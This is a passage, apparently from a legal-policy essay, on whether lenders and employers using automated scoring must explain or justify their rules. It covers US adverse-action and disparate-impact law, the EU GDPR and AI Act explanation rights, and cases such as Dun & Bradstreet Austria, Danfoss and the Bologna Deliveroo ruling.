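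Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that the CFPB issued a second circular in 2023, which says lenders may not rely on the sample form's checklist if the listed reasons do not accurately identify why they refused someone. On the CFPB's reading, if a model marked an applicant down because of her phone bills, the lender could not tick "limited credit experience" merely because it was the closest option.

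The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. It also withdrew a 2024 circular on the use of algorithmic scores in hiring. The CFPB's reasons, as summarised by the law firm Krieg DeVault, concerned guidance in general rather than algorithms. It held that nobody is entitled to rely on guidance that goes beyond the law, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only if doing so would reduce the compliance burden.

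The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, which the circulars had only interpreted. Lenders still have to give specific reasons, and the official commentary that Selbst and Barocas quote requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. An applicant who received a misleading letter could therefore still make the argument in the circulars, but she could not present it as the agency's current position.

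### An employer's reason and the test for pretext

Employers in the United States often give rejected job applicants no reason. But if an applicant sues for direct discrimination, the court may expect the employer to provide one. Many courts use a procedure from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1973 under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

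The procedure has three steps. First, the claimant presents evidence that makes discrimination plausible, for example that she was qualified and that the employer rejected her and kept looking for someone else. The employer must then give a lawful reason for its decision. Finally, the claimant may try to show that this reason is a pretext and not the real reason the employer rejected her. According to a 1993 Supreme Court decision that Selbst and Barocas cite, a jury may infer discrimination from its disbelief of the employer's reason and the claimant's initial evidence.

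Suppose Ana applies for a job and sues after the employer rejects her. The employer tells the court that it prefers people who have lived in the area for at least three years. If she can show that it hired two men who had just moved there, the jury may conclude that this preference was not the true reason for rejecting her. If the employer applied the preference to everyone, she will find it much harder to win, even if nobody can see what it has to do with the work.

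The employer has to give a true explanation of its own motive. The reason must be lawful, but it need not be good. Even Creel and Hellman's manager, who interviews only people with purple shoelaces, has a defence if he really does choose applicants that way. By contrast, the appeal courts that Babic and colleagues describe review the stated reasons and not the real motive.

In practice, a bad reason may be hard to believe. Jurors who cannot imagine why anyone would care about shoelaces may suspect that the manager is hiding something. That suspicion is sensible when a person made the decision, because people usually have some reason for their preferences. It is less sensible when a computer found the rule in old records, since an employer may sincerely use a statistical relationship that makes no sense to anyone.

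Looking for a hidden motive also misses much of what can go wrong with automated hiring. If the employer's software gave Ana 48 points and the employer interviews only people with 60 or more, her low score is the true reason she was rejected. She might prove that the score was a pretext if the employer had waived the pass mark for men. But if the employer applied the same rule to everyone, her complaint is about the rule itself, and she would have to bring it under the law on indirect discrimination.

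The future of this procedure is uncertain. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a different rule that had made some discrimination claims harder to bring. Constangy's *Justice Thomas continues to ask litigants to challenge McDonnell Douglas standard* notes that the Court only assumed, "without deciding", that courts may use the three steps at summary judgment, when a judge can end a case without a trial. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote separately to criticise the procedure. Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* quotes his objection that requiring proof of pretext "demands more than the text of Title VII".

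One reason for this objection is that an employer can have several motives for a decision. Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential Castaway Part 2* describes a petition noting that Title VII itself allows for this possibility. An employer might be biased against both recent movers and women. The reason it gives Ana would then be true but incomplete, so she could not show that it was false.

The federal appeals courts for the Fourth and Tenth Circuits have already responded to the criticism by relaxing the last step, citing the two justices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workers Chip Away at Decades-Old Workplace Bias Test in Courts* (2025). The Supreme Court turned down a challenge to the procedure in January 2026, and Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking summary judgment in employment discrimination litigation* (2026) noted that federal courts still disagreed about whether claimants must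 follow it. The Court later refused to review another such case, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*. *McDonnell Douglas* therefore remains in force, but what a claimant has to prove at the last step depends partly on which court hears her case. An employer that cites a low score from a computer is nearly always giving a true reason, but a true reason alone will be less likely to defeat a claim if more courts relax that step.

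### Three European rights

EU law contains three rights to an explanation that a refused person might use:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for | Start date in the law as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | 25 May 2018 |
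| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with such effects that rely on certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear account of the assessment, including its logic and effects | 20 November 2026 |

The GDPR and the AI Act apply directly throughout the EU. A directive instead requires each member state to pass its own law, so a borrower relies on the national version. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk AI systems, so anyone relying on Article 86 will need to check the date from which it applies.

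Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that seriously affect them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

In a 2023 case about the credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Górski explains. The ruling largely prevents credit bureaus from avoiding the rules on automated decisions by arguing that they only supply a score and the lender decides.

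For years scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the introductory text, while the articles use the phrase "meaningful information". In 2018, Selbst and Barocas thought this information would mostly concern how a model works in general. The Court later settled the main point in a dispute over a cheap phone contract.

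### The ten-euro phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract that would have cost ten euros a month. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet, which had found her credit standing too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the logic of the assessment, but the bureau objected that the logic was a trade secret.

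An Austrian court ruled against the bureau in 2019. The bureau had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally. The court found that this was too little for her to understand how the bureau had reached the score. The bureau added nothing after the ruling. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, still decided that the bureau had done enough, so CK went back to court.

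This time the court appointed an expert. He thought CK needed the personal data the bureau had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. He thought she should also receive a list of scores that the bureau had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the bureau's account was true. She had good reason to check, because the information the bureau had sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the phone company had refused her because of a bad assessment.

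The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the system works and the result it produced. The organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", however complex the system is, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation.

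The right exists so that people can contest decisions and give their point of view, and the Court thought they could not do so properly without understanding the reasons that led the organisation to its decision. The judgment does not require the organisation to show that those reasons were good. If Ana lived in Vienna, her lender could tell her that it had used her payment record, her debt and her address, and that she would have passed with debt below 35% of her income, but it would not have to justify the 35% limit.

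The words "actually applied" still prevent a lender from meeting this duty by having a language model write a plausible argument for refusing Ana, or by mentioning the job she lost the day before she applied, because neither affected her score. The same words may make the duty hard to meet for lenders with complex models. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the bioethicist Peter Douglas objects that methods like LIME only approximate what such a model does, and that people cannot rely on approximations to identify or overturn unfair decisions. He would restrict fully automated decisions to models that people can follow, and would not automate predictions about human choices at all, including whether someone will default on a car loan.

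The Court dealt separately with mistakes in the data. Another part of Article 15 lets people ask for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, and they can then have errors corrected. This would let Ana find an error in her address history that a counterfactual about her debt would not reveal.

### Trade secrets and checking the account

An explanation may contain trade secrets or other people's personal data. The Court held that the organisation must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The Court ruled that a country may not settle the question in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

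CK therefore has no automatic right to the list of other people's scores that the expert wanted her to have. The Austrian court had worried that a company could send people false information undetected if nobody could check it. Under the judgment, an authority or a court can check it on CK's behalf. The Court also required the bureau to explain the difference between the good result it had reported to her and the bad one that led the phone company to refuse her.

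*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a comment on the judgment, calls it a first step because consumers still cannot directly demand the weight of each factor. Whether they see the weights depends on how authorities balance the interests involved. An applicant assessed with a simple scorecard may not need the weights, but without them it is hard to show that a factor counts for too much.

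### Decisions in which a person takes part

The rights in the GDPR apply only if the decision is solely automated, although the SCHUFA case made this condition easier to meet. Suppose a loan officer looks at Ana's score, reads her file and then refuses her. She might have to argue about how much the score influenced him before she could ask for an explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if they are not solely automated. A person who considers that such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A rejected job applicant might learn that the software ranked her 40th of 200 and that a manager interviewed only the first 20. She could object if the employer had told her that people read every application. But the article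 does not expressly entitle her to the employer's reasons for trusting the ranking.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because borrowers already have that right under Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18 covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, so Ana would not have to show that the computer made the decision. The lender must explain the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. Ana can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the decision.

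### Whether the credit right includes a justification

Górski considers it unclear what a lender must provide as the "logic" of an assessment. The lender might only mention that it used an AI system. It might also describe the system's place in its procedures, list the data used, state how much each factor counts in general or in the applicant's case, or disclose the formulas.

He rejects readings that stop at technical information like this. National courts had sometimes accepted quite narrow readings of the GDPR's similar wording. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required organisations to disclose only the general weights, which are the same for everyone. Under that approach, Ana's lender could tell her only that payment record counts for up to 40 points, debt for up to 30 and address for up to 20. Payment record comes first on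 that list and is the only criterion on which she got full marks, so the list could easily mislead her about why she was refused. An adviser to the Court of Justice had recommended in the SCHUFA case that people receive both the general weights and the reasons for their own result. The Court later held that the right covers the result as well, so general weights alone are probably no longer enough.

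Górski would go further and require a legal justification. He compares lenders with judges, and also argues from the purpose of the right, which is to give consumers information they can use to protect their interests. Technical explanations rarely do this. When researchers showed lawyers passages that an AI system had marked as important, even the lawyers were unsure what to make of these explanations. Górski concludes that a lender should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connect them to its decision with a logical argument that both the applicant and a supervisor could examine.

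He finds some support in the wording of Article 18, which mentions the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. He takes this as a sign that describing the model is not enough. He also cites official guidelines on the GDPR, under which organisations should state why they consider certain kinds of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. He adds that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification when an organisation processes data automatically.

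The guidelines help his case more than the wording of Article 18 does, because an account of why address history is relevant to lending would be at least part of a justification. The word "effects" in Article 18 most naturally refers to what the processing did to the decision, which a lender can describe without defending. The argument from usefulness is also incomplete, since an explanation can be useful without justifying anything. If Ana learns that paying off a little over 1,500 dollars would have got her the loan, she knows what to do next. The Court of Justice seems to think that information like this may be enough under the GDPR, which makes it harder to argue that the Directive, whose wording is very similar, must require more.

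Górski argues more convincingly that people need something to argue against if they are to contest a decision. Article 18(3) of the Directive strengthens this point. It requires lenders to use "relevant and accurate information" about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate. Górski mentions it as a safeguard against lenders who would draw on people's social networks, but Ana could also use it to ask the lender to review its refusal, on the ground that a recent move is not relevant financial information. The lender would then have to show that the scorecard's address criterion belongs in a credit assessment, rather than give her another list of factors and weights. Its answer would apply to everyone who lost points for moving.

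## What discrimination law requires of the rule itself

A lender can usually comply with the laws on notices and explanations without defending its rule, but it may have to defend a rule that turns away more women than men, or more people of one ethnic group than another. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The nearest American equivalent is disparate impact. A claimant doesn't have to prove a bad motive, so a lender cannot answer the claim just by giving its true reason for refusing her.

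The idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power had openly kept Black employees at a North Carolina plant in its lowest-paid department. The company required a high school diploma for work in most other departments, and it added two aptitude tests on the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act took effect in 1965. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the company required a diploma were doing their jobs well without one. The Court held that the diploma requirement and the tests were unlawful, although the lower courts had not found that the company adopted them to discriminate.

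Other countries copied the idea. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) reports that *Griggs* impressed British politicians visiting the United States and that Britain then included indirect discrimination in its sex discrimination law of 1975 and its race relations law of 1976. The European Union now also has directives against indirect discrimination.

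### Showing a disadvantage

A claimant first shows that the rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The organisation then has to justify the rule, and the court may consider whether a different rule would have served the same purpose with less harm.

Suppose that Ana's lender receives 100 applications from each of two ethnic groups and approves 60 from one and 42 from the other. The second group's approval rate is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70 of the first group's. This ratio is below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which Kirat and colleagues describe. US federal agencies adopted the rule for hiring in 1978, and it treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of discrimination.

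The ratio is only a rough guide. If the lender treated the two groups alike, a gap as large as 60 against 42 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Approving six of ten applicants in one group and four of ten in the other gives an even lower ratio, 0.67, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The ratio also depends on whether people count approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 95% of another has a ratio of 0.97, yet it refuses the second group two and a half times as often.

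### Business necessity and the European test

In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court said that an employer could defend a requirement as a business necessity if it had a "manifest relationship" to the job. Congress wrote the defence into Title VII in 1991, and an employer must now show that its practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". In practice this is less strict than "necessity" suggests, because an employer does not have to prove that its business would fail without the rule.

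Lenders have had a similar defence. *Keeping Fintech Fair* (2017), an article in the Federal Reserve publication *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, explains that a policy with a disparate impact may be unlawful unless it meets a legitimate business need that the lender cannot reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Cost and profitability may count as business needs. In 2015, two federal agencies alleged that a mortgage lender's policies on brokers' fees and pricing made minority borrowers pay more, and that no business necessity justified this.

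Under the EU directives, the organisation must show that its rule pursues a legitimate aim and that the means are "appropriate and necessary". Avoiding loans that people cannot repay is a legitimate aim for Ana's lender. The address criterion is appropriate if it helps the lender avoid such loans, and necessary if no less harmful criterion would work equally well. This test comes from the Court of Justice's judgment in *Bilka* (1986), a case about a German department store that excluded most part-time workers, who were mainly women, from its pension scheme. The store wanted to discourage part-time work because, it said, part-timers tended to refuse late-afternoon and Saturday shifts. The Court required the store to show that its policy met a real need and was an appropriate and necessary way of meeting it.

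European judges can also weigh the harm against the aim. In a Bulgarian case, *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had hung its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read, but put them at normal height elsewhere. The company wanted to prevent tampering, which the Court accepted as a legitimate aim. But the Court told the Bulgarian court to consider whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to that aim, even if nothing else would have worked as well. The American test has no separate step for weighing harm against aim, so a rule could pass that test and still be unlawful in Europe.

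Kirat and colleagues consider American law harder for claimants than European law. US claimants must identify the particular practice that causes the disadvantage, and Kirat and colleagues think Europe has no equivalent requirement. They also find that US courts' approach to business necessity favours employers, while the Court of Justice's approach is more balanced. But the EU directives cover race and sex discrimination in services such as lending, and age, religion, disability and sexual orientation discrimination only at work, although some member states go further.

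### Whether each criterion needs its own defence

Suppose the lender tries to justify its scorecard by showing that past borrowers with high scores defaulted much less often than those with low scores. The claimant accepts the figures but objects that length of residence has nothing to do with repaying a loan.

Whether the lender has said enough depends on whether each feature must be related to repayment or only the model as a whole. Selbst and Barocas point out that a model can have a manifest relationship to job performance even if none of its individual features does. On this view, an employer needs to show only that the outcome the model predicts is clearly related to performance and that the predictions are statistically valid, so a hiring model that used which fruit applicants eat for breakfast could pass.

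The condition about the outcome still rules out poor proxies, such as using medical spending to measure medical need. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. People with an immigrant background may live further from work and get stuck in traffic more often. The company would first have to show that lateness is a good measure of performance.

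People who want each feature to have its own defence often cite *Keeping Fintech Fair*, which advises lenders to ask of any new kind of data, "what is the nexus with creditworthiness?" The connection is obvious for a small firm's financial records but not for the school an applicant attended, and the article warns that a more speculative nexus generally means a higher legal risk. Selbst and Barocas explain the advice as a precaution. If a lender uses a feature that makes no sense, a claimant can argue that it is a poor substitute for something more sensible that the lender should have measured directly. They doubt that the law forbids such substitutes, but a lender can avoid the question by not using them. Grimmelmann and Westreich's presumption against the police department's use of musical taste rests on similar reasoning.

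The article is weak authority for a legal requirement. Its questions are meant to guide early product development, not replace legal review, and a disclaimer says the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors does not necessarily agree with such articles. An earlier article in Consumer Compliance Outlook (2016) also raised concerns about data without a "broadly agreed upon or empirically established nexus with creditworthiness". The word "or" suggests that a lender without a convincing explanation could rely on evidence instead. The CFPB took a similar approach in 2017 to Upstart, a lender that considered applicants' education. The agency said it had no current plans to act against Upstart under the credit discrimination law, on condition that the company tested its lending for fairness and reported the results.

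The statutes and cases also do not require an intuitive explanation. The 1978 federal guidelines on hiring let an employer defend a test by showing a statistically significant relationship between people's scores and their performance at work. But an organisation cannot always defend part of a rule by justifying the rule as a whole. Under Title VII, a claimant normally has to challenge a particular practice, and may challenge the whole process only if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". Ana's address criterion is easy to separate, because anyone with the lender's data can remove it and recalculate the scores. In a neural network with hundreds of interacting features, separation may be impossible, and the employer would then defend the model as a whole.

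In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court also refused to let good overall results excuse a harmful part of the process. The state used a written test to decide which employees could be considered for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that these final results excused the test. The Court disagreed because the test had still kept some Black candidates from competing at all. The case applies less directly to a scorecard, because lower debt could have offset Ana's address, while nothing could offset a failed test.

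So the law seems to support a position between the two sides. Statistical evidence can justify a rule that nobody finds intuitive, but the evidence has to concern whichever part of the rule the claimant can isolate. Otherwise an organisation could hide a useless criterion inside a good model. Suppose 5% of the lender's borrowers default whether or not it uses the address criterion, because the criterion adds nothing to what payment record and debt already predict. The scorecard as a whole would still predict repayment well, but that would not justify continuing to lower people's scores for moving.

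### A less discriminatory scorecard

Even a useful criterion may lose its justification if something better is available. Suppose the lender tries replacing the address criterion with a record of whether applicants pay their rent on time:

| | With address | With rent payments |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the first group | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Approved in the second group | 42 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
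| Ratio of approval rates | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Borrowers who default | 5.0% | 5.1% |

The lender might defend the old rule by arguing that it leads to fewer defaults. Whether this works depends on how good an alternative has to be. Selbst and Barocas describe the test as whether there were "equally effective" ways to accomplish the task, and a rule with a 5.1% default rate is not quite as effective as one with a 5.0% rate. In the version in *Keeping Fintech Fair*, the lender must be unable to meet its need "reasonably" by other means, and it would be hard to call one extra default per thousand loans unreasonable. The difference may not even be real, because if the lender made 10,000 loans under each rule, chance alone could easily produce a gap several times as large.

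The lender might argue instead that the new rule would cost it money. With 10,000 applicants from each group, the old rule leads to 10,200 loans and 510 defaults, and the new one to 11,400 loans and about 581 defaults. If the lender earns 40 dollars from each borrower who repays and loses 600 dollars on each who defaults, its profit is:

old rule: 9,690 × 40 − 510 × 600 = 81,600 dollars

new rule: about 10,819 × 40 − 581 × 600 = about 84,000 dollars

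The new rule has a slightly higher default rate, but the lender earns more because it makes 1,200 more loans. If the lender earned only 35 dollars from each borrower who repaid, the old rule would be about 3,300 dollars more profitable. A court would then have to decide whether that extra profit justifies refusing 1,200 more people.

The lender may have better reasons for keeping the address criterion. Homeowners and people who live with their parents pay no rent, rent records may cost money, and landlords may report them carelessly. The lender would need evidence that these problems are serious, and it might be able to avoid some of them. *Keeping Fintech Fair* describes "second chance" scoring, in which a lender uses new data only for people it would otherwise refuse. If Ana's lender kept the old scorecard and looked at rent payments only after a refusal, no one could be refused a loan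 because of the new data.

The original explanation of the address criterion is still as convincing as before. Moving is still expensive, and recent movers may still default more often. The lender could have relied on that evidence until someone tried using rent payments, but now it also has to explain why it does not use rent payments. Someone who judged the criterion by intuition alone could not know that its justification had changed.

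American and European law differ on who has to look for a less harmful alternative to a rule. Under Title VII, the claimant must identify one that the employer refuses to adopt, although the employer usually has the data needed to find it. In Europe, the organisation has to prove that its rule is necessary. Organisations can often build several equally accurate rules, so a search may well find one that does less harm, but an organisation has little reason to search if it expects the claimant to do so.

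Some critics object that choosing a rule for its effect on racial groups is direct discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had done well. The Court found that the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been unlawful. But it said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it. Ana's lender therefore faces less legal risk if it compares scorecards during development than if it changes the results after people have applied.

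### When nobody can see how the rule works

Ana cannot work out the lender's approval rate for each group from her own refusal. The lender may not know these rates either, because US law generally bars lenders from asking about race except for certain loans, such as mortgages. A secret or inscrutable rule makes discrimination even harder to prove. In response, European courts have sometimes made the organisation bear the consequences of a lack of transparency.

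The leading case, *Danfoss* (1989), concerned a Danish company that paid the same basic wage to everyone in a grade but added individual supplements for things like flexibility, training and length of service. Within the grades, women earned on average 6.85% less than men. The women could not tell how the company had calculated their supplements, so they could not identify the criterion that had lowered their pay. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women show that they earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

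The Court also considered the criteria one at a time. If rewarding training or flexible hours put women at a disadvantage, the company would have to show that these mattered for the specific tasks its employees did. It did not have to justify rewarding length of service, because the Court thought people with longer service have more experience and generally do their jobs better. The Court accepted this intuitive explanation as a justification without asking for evidence. The Court partly retreated from this position in *Cadman* (2006), where it held that an employer must justify the criterion if an employee provides evidence that raises serious doubts about it.

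Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia, had even less evidence than the women in *Danfoss*, who had figures for average pay. A German company rejected her without an interview for a job she was qualified for, then advertised the job again and rejected her again. It gave no reasons and did not tell her whether it had hired anyone else. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that EU discrimination law gave her no right to this information. But a national court could treat the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts suggesting discrimination, along with her qualifications and the two rejections. If there are enough such facts, the company has to prove that it did not discriminate.

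This gives employers a reason to explain their decisions even when they have no duty to do so. It is a weaker incentive than a right to information, because an employer's silence is only one factor, and a court considers it only if the applicant sues.

An Italian court applied similar reasoning to an algorithm. Until late 2020, the delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders in Italy by reliability and by how often they worked at busy times. Riders with the best scores could book shifts at 11 a.m. on Mondays, while others had to wait until the afternoon, when the best shifts might be gone. Riders could lose points if they cancelled a shift less than 24 hours before it started or did not turn up. Three trade union bodies sued because the system treated riders who were on strike the same as riders who simply stayed at home.

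The court in Bologna ruled for the unions on 31 December 2020. Italian courts count trade union membership among the personal beliefs that discrimination law protects, and the ranking put riders who went on strike at a particular disadvantage. Deliveroo could not disprove this because it had not shown in enough detail how it calculated the scores. The court also noted that the system made exceptions for certain accidents and for faults in the app, so Deliveroo could take account of riders' reasons for missing a shift but had chosen not to do so for strikes. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions 50,000 euros.

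The unions could show from the rule itself that strikers would do worse, without the approval rates that a four-fifths calculation requires, because EU law also covers rules that would put a group at a disadvantage. This approach works when people know roughly what the rule is. If Deliveroo had used hundreds of facts about its riders to predict who would miss a shift, the unions might have needed statistics to show that strikers did worse, and *Danfoss* would have been the more useful case.

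American law has no general rule like the one in *Danfoss*. The provision on practices that cannot be separated helps the claimant somewhat, since she does not have to identify which part of the process is harmful. But she still has to show that the process as a whole disadvantages her group, and the employer's silence does not prove this.

### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

The US government has been withdrawing from this area of law. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, traces the changes to an executive order of April 2025 that directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. By December 2026 the position differed from one field to another:

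| Field | Where the rule comes from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII itself | Still law, but agencies have orders not to enforce it |
| Housing and home loans | The Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 | Still law, but the housing department has proposed removing its own regulations |
| Other loans | Regulation B, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Removed from the regulation in July 2026, and now before the courts |
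| Programmes that receive federal money | Regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Several departments have rescinded them |

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and agencies cannot repeal a statute, so rejected job applicants can still sue employers even if no agency will help them. The Supreme Court recognised similar claims under the Fair Housing Act in a 2015 case from Texas. The housing department set out how such claims work in a 2013 rule, as the Federal Register (2026) recounts, and in January 2026 it proposed to eliminate its regulations on the subject. Removing them would leave the details to the courts but would not overturn the 2015 decision.

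Protection was always weaker where it depended on regulations alone. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that the Justice Department published a rule in December 2025 rescinding its disparate impact provisions for programmes receiving federal money. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the transportation department followed in June 2026, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the education department did so in July. Private individuals have not been able to sue under these regulations since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, so the regulations mattered only as long as the government was willing to enforce them.

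For Ana's lender, the important change is to Regulation B. NCLC notes that the regulation had referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, since 1977. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that removed these references. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) quotes the new text, under which the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) summarises the CFPB's argument that the Act's ban on discriminating "on the basis of" a trait does not refer to the effects of an action. The old regulation had relied instead on the Act's legislative history as evidence of what Congress intended.

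Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. Two advocacy groups and two companies that help lenders find bias in their models filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the two sides will be filing arguments until January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, which it thinks may well agree with the CFPB because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports such claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second lawsuit on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

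Unless one of these lawsuits succeeds, an applicant for a personal loan has no federal regulation to rely on if the address criterion disadvantages her group. She could argue that the Act itself still covers such rules, but the agency that interprets it disagrees. If she wants a mortgage instead, she can use the Fair Housing Act.

State law may also help her. According to KPMG, the CFPB notes that its rule leaves state laws on disparate impact unchanged. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules against discrimination. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections.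 An Illinois law in effect since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups.

A Massachusetts case shows how a state can challenge a single feature of a model. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Earnest's model had used the average default rate at the college an applicant attended, which the attorney general alleged disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The feature is intuitively connected to default, since graduates of some colleges earn less than others. It also counts other students' defaults against an applicant. Because the company settled, no court decided whether the feature was justified.

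### Rules that the law does not reach

Even at its strongest, the law on indirect discrimination requires an organisation to justify its rule only to a court or a regulator. If the lender persuades a judge that the address criterion is necessary, it does not have to persuade Ana, and if it settles, it may never have to state its reasons in public. An applicant who does not sue will usually not be told the reasons.

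The organisation also does not have to justify its rule unless the rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A lender with a ratio of 0.70 can avoid this requirement without helping anyone. If it kept approving 42 of the 100 applicants in the second group but cut its approvals in the first from 60 to 47, its ratio would rise to 0.89. Thirteen more people would be without a loan, and the rule might be no better.

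Suppose another lender deducts points from every applicant whose phone number ends in an odd digit. Phone numbers have nothing to do with repayment, so the lender refuses some applicants arbitrarily. But odd digits are about equally common among men and women and in every ethnic group, so nobody can show that the rule puts one of these groups at a disadvantage, and the lender never has to defend it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes that governments are often legally required to have a rational basis for their decisions, but that private companies are often free to make completely arbitrary ones.

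Machine learning may make such cases more common. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that AI systems can sort people into new classes that do not correlate with any protected trait, and that most discrimination statutes do not cover these classes. Such sorting can still be unfair, for instance if it makes poor people poorer.

Other laws sometimes prohibit the use of a strange rule, but often for reasons other than its strangeness. *Keeping Fintech Fair* describes a case against CompuCredit, a credit card company whose scoring model penalised customers for using their cards to pay for services such as marriage counselling, therapy and tyre repairs. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had failed to tell customers that their spending could reduce their credit limits. A company that disclosed the same rule in advance could have avoided that complaint without explaining why people who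 see a marriage counsellor should get less credit.
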